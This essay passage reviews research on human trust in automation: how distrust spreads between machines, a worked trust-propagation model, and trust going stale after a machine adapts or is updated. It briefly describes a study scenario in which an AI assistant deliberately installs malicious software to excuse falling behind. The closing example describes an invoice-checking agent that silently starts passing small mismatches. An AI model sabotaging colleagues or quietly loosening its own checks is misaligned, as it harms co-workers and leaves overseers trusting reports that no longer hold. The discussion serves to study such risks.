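With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room system. The researchers conclude that separate voices encouraged component-specific trust. But with one voice, trust in the three good systems rose. System-wide trust, as Keller and Rice define it, would have lowered it instead. Because the good systems never failed, the students who heard one voice had better-calibrated trust. These students may have judged the good systems by contrast with the bad one, and Lopez and colleagues cite earlier work by Ross that found a similar effect.

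The voices also made no significant difference to how often students used each system. In both groups, the assistant announced which room's lights it had failed to set, so students didn't have to work out where the fault was. The task was easy enough that students set the lights by hand more than half the time.

Experience may do more than design to help people judge each machine separately. In studies by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Their trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues point out that these participants returned for several sessions, while most experiments that found system-wide trust gave people less than an hour with the machines. Many of those experiments also imposed time pressure or a second task, which leaves people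 less attention for tracking each machine separately.

Experienced fighter pilots also seem able to tell drones apart, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* describes the design of what appears to be the same study. Sixteen pilots flew with four drones in a cockpit simulator, and in some scenarios one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. The pilots then chose a drone to attack a valuable target.

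Flying experience is only one possible explanation for the result. The pilots also always knew which drone had erred, because they had 20 seconds to report it and an air battle manager told them if they did not. The fault itself was brief and visible, whereas a drone that had learned a worse search pattern might still fly in perfect formation, so its fault could be harder to notice.

### From one AI to all AIs

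Distrust can also spread to machines that do quite different jobs. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake trusted the aircraft's automation less than those who read about an uneventful flight. The ratings covered the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens as well as the masks. A second survey of 120 people found the same pattern after a rental car's low-fuel light came on with a nearly full tank.

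These participants had no other information about the aircraft or the car, and a false alarm may suggest poor maintenance, so some general loss of trust was reasonable. People who disliked automation failures more strongly lost more trust in the devices that hadn't failed. Age, gender and income did not predict the loss, but only about 50 people in the first survey and 60 in the second read about a failure, too few to rule out modest effects.

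*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one AI's misconduct changes people's opinion of AIs in general. Participants read about an assistant at work that either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Installing the software disrupted the work of the assistant's colleagues.

The first study had 720 participants, who read about either a chatbot or a human assistant and then rated assistants of that kind. The second had 684 participants. In that study, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each row gives the ratings from participants whose assistant belonged to that group.

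| Group | After normal behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, the sabotage affected opinions of chatbot and human assistants to a similar degree. In the second, it lowered people's opinion of AIs in general but not of humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are. Participants had a better opinion of AIs than of humans to begin with, however, and even after the sabotage they thought AIs less likely to act immorally.

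The studies measured moral judgements, but a person might think AIs slightly less moral and still trust one to check invoices. Intentional sabotage is also different from an ordinary mistake. Research by Longoni and colleagues, which Manoli's team cites, is more closely related to trust. Across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, mistakes by an AI in government welfare programmes affected opinions of other AIs more than a human's mistakes affected opinions of other humans. A bad update to one company's agent could therefore reduce trust in other companies' agents, even if those agents have not changed.

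### What a teammate's report adds

People also form opinions of machines they have never used, based on what colleagues tell them. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) presents a mathematical model of this process, the trust inference and propagation model. It keeps two running totals for each pairing of a person with a machine, α for good experience and β for bad. Expected trust is α/(α + β).

After the person works with the machine herself, the totals become

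α + s · p and β + f · (1 − p)

Here p is the share of tasks the machine got right, and s and f are how strongly she reacts to successes and failures. After a teammate reports his trust in the machine, they become

α + ŝ · w · max(0, r − t) and β + f̂ · w · max(0, t − r)

Here r is the trust her teammate reports, t is her own current trust, and w is her trust in the teammate. The coefficients ŝ and f̂ are how strongly she reacts to reports that are better and worse, respectively, than her own opinion. Her trust stays the same if r equals t. Otherwise it moves towards r, and moves further the more she trusts the teammate.

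Suppose an operator starts with α at 6 and β at 4. Let s and f each be 2, ŝ and f̂ each be 4, and her trust in her teammate be 0.8. She first works with a drone that gets nine of ten locations right. Her teammate then works with the drone and reports how much he trusts it.

| Event | α | β | Her trust in the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 4.0 | 60% |
| She sees it get 9 of 10 right | 7.8 | 4.2 | 65% |
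| Her teammate then reports 90% | 8.6 | 4.2 | 67% |
| Or her teammate reports 40% instead | 7.8 | 5.0 | 61% |

The good report adds 4 × 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.65), or 0.8, to α. The bad report adds the same amount to β, but it moves her trust about twice as far because she already had more good experience than bad.

Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones. One drone was 90 percent accurate and the other 60 percent. In each of 15 sessions, each person was randomly assigned a drone and had three seconds to judge each of ten locations. Afterwards they rated the drone they had used and showed that rating to their teammate. Each then rated the other drone and the teammate.

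On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version that ignored teammates' reports had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. The improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.001 for both drones) but small, at less than 0.03 for each. For a few participants, whose trust swung up and down, the model captured only the general trend.

This comparison favours the full model, which had six adjustable numbers while the simpler version had four. Guo and colleagues fitted the full model separately to each person's 16 ratings of each drone, then measured the errors on those same ratings. Extra adjustable numbers usually improve such a fit even if they describe nothing real. Predicting ratings held back from the fitting would be a stricter test, and so would a comparison with pairs who never saw each other's ratings.

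A later experiment, *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), used a similar task to compare pairs of friends and pairs of strangers among 64 participants. Trust in the drones passed between teammates in both groups. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but their reports did not affect a teammate's trust in the drones significantly more than strangers' reports did.

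That result fits poorly with the model, which multiplies the effect of a report by trust in the person who makes it. Perhaps people trust a friend's character but don't think the friend is a better judge of drones. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Each report in these experiments was a single honest number, which leaves out what a new partner most needs to know. A soldier who rates her drone at 90 percent may mean that it is excellent on roads and that she checks the roofs herself, but her colleague would learn only the rating.

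### A machine that has adapted to someone else

A machine can deserve one partner's trust and still work badly with the next. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other brief hints. Regular partners may agree that a hint about colour also means "play your newest card". An agent that had learned this convention from one person would misread a beginner who meant only the colour. The agent would be as skilled as before, but the new pair would score badly until one of them adjusted.

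People who join a temporary team have to decide how far to rely on their partners before working with them. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) applies the idea of swift trust, which comes from research on temporary groups of people, to robots. A newcomer has to judge the robot by its reputation, its appearance or her general opinion of robots, none of which shows her whose habits it has learned.

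Nikolaidis and Shah's drilling experiment suggests how a robot and a new partner can recover from such a mismatch. Each robot's starting policy conflicted with its partner's preferences, much as if it had trained with someone who worked the opposite way, and swapping roles resolved most of the conflict. The researchers did not ask people how much they trusted the robot before it adapted to them, so we don't know how much the initial conflict reduced their trust.

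*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports a multitasking experiment that paired new people with an agent trained on earlier users' data. Trust and performance were not clearly better when the agent kept adapting to the new people.

That agent was trained on data from several users, so it may have learned what most people have in common. A machine that spent a year with one person would learn more of that person's peculiarities, and a new partner might find it harder to work with. Neither experiment tested what happens when someone takes over a machine that has adapted to another person, as a soldier would when borrowing another crew's customised drone.

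### When the machine has changed since it earned its reputation

A machine's reputation can also mislead people after the machine changes. In Guo and colleagues' model, as in the Bayesian model of how people revise their expectations, old results count as much as new ones because the totals α and β never shrink. Suppose a veteran operator has 90 units of good experience with a drone and 10 of bad, and a newer colleague has 9 and 1. Both trust it 90 percent. An update then lowers the drone's accuracy to 50 percent, and each operator works ten sessions with it. If each session adds half a unit to both totals, the veteran's trust falls only to 86 percent, while her colleague's falls to 70.

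If they now compare ratings, the coefficients from the earlier example imply that the veteran's report raises her colleague's trust by about 0.8 points, while the colleague's warning lowers the veteran's trust by only 0.4 points. The veteran's opinion is more outdated because her record is longer, yet she has more influence in the model. If she had cut the weight of her old record to a tenth when she heard about the update, her trust would also have fallen to 70 percent.

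The drones in Guo and colleagues' experiment kept the same accuracy throughout, so the data can't show whether people hold on to old experience in this way. Real operators may adjust faster. The students in Strickland and colleagues' experiments, for example, gave heavy weight to an adviser's most recent answer. But someone who knows a machine only by reputation hasn't seen its recent answers. She depends on her informant to notice the change, and people who have stopped checking a machine often don't.

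A rating would be more useful if it came with the software version, the date and the kind of work it covers. For a machine that adapts to its users, the rating should also include which partner the machine was working with when it was rated. The service record that the Defense Science Board proposed could hold these details, but a newcomer would still need to know which of the machine's behaviors have changed.

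Suppose the accountant goes on leave in November and tells her stand-in that the agent has caught every mismatch this year. She believes this, but it stopped being true in October, when the agent added its ten-euro rule. Like her, the stand-in leaves the unflagged invoices unopened. She would protect him better by telling him that the agent learns from her approvals and that she has been approving small differences. He could then open a few unflagged invoices to check whether the agent had started to pass small differences itself.
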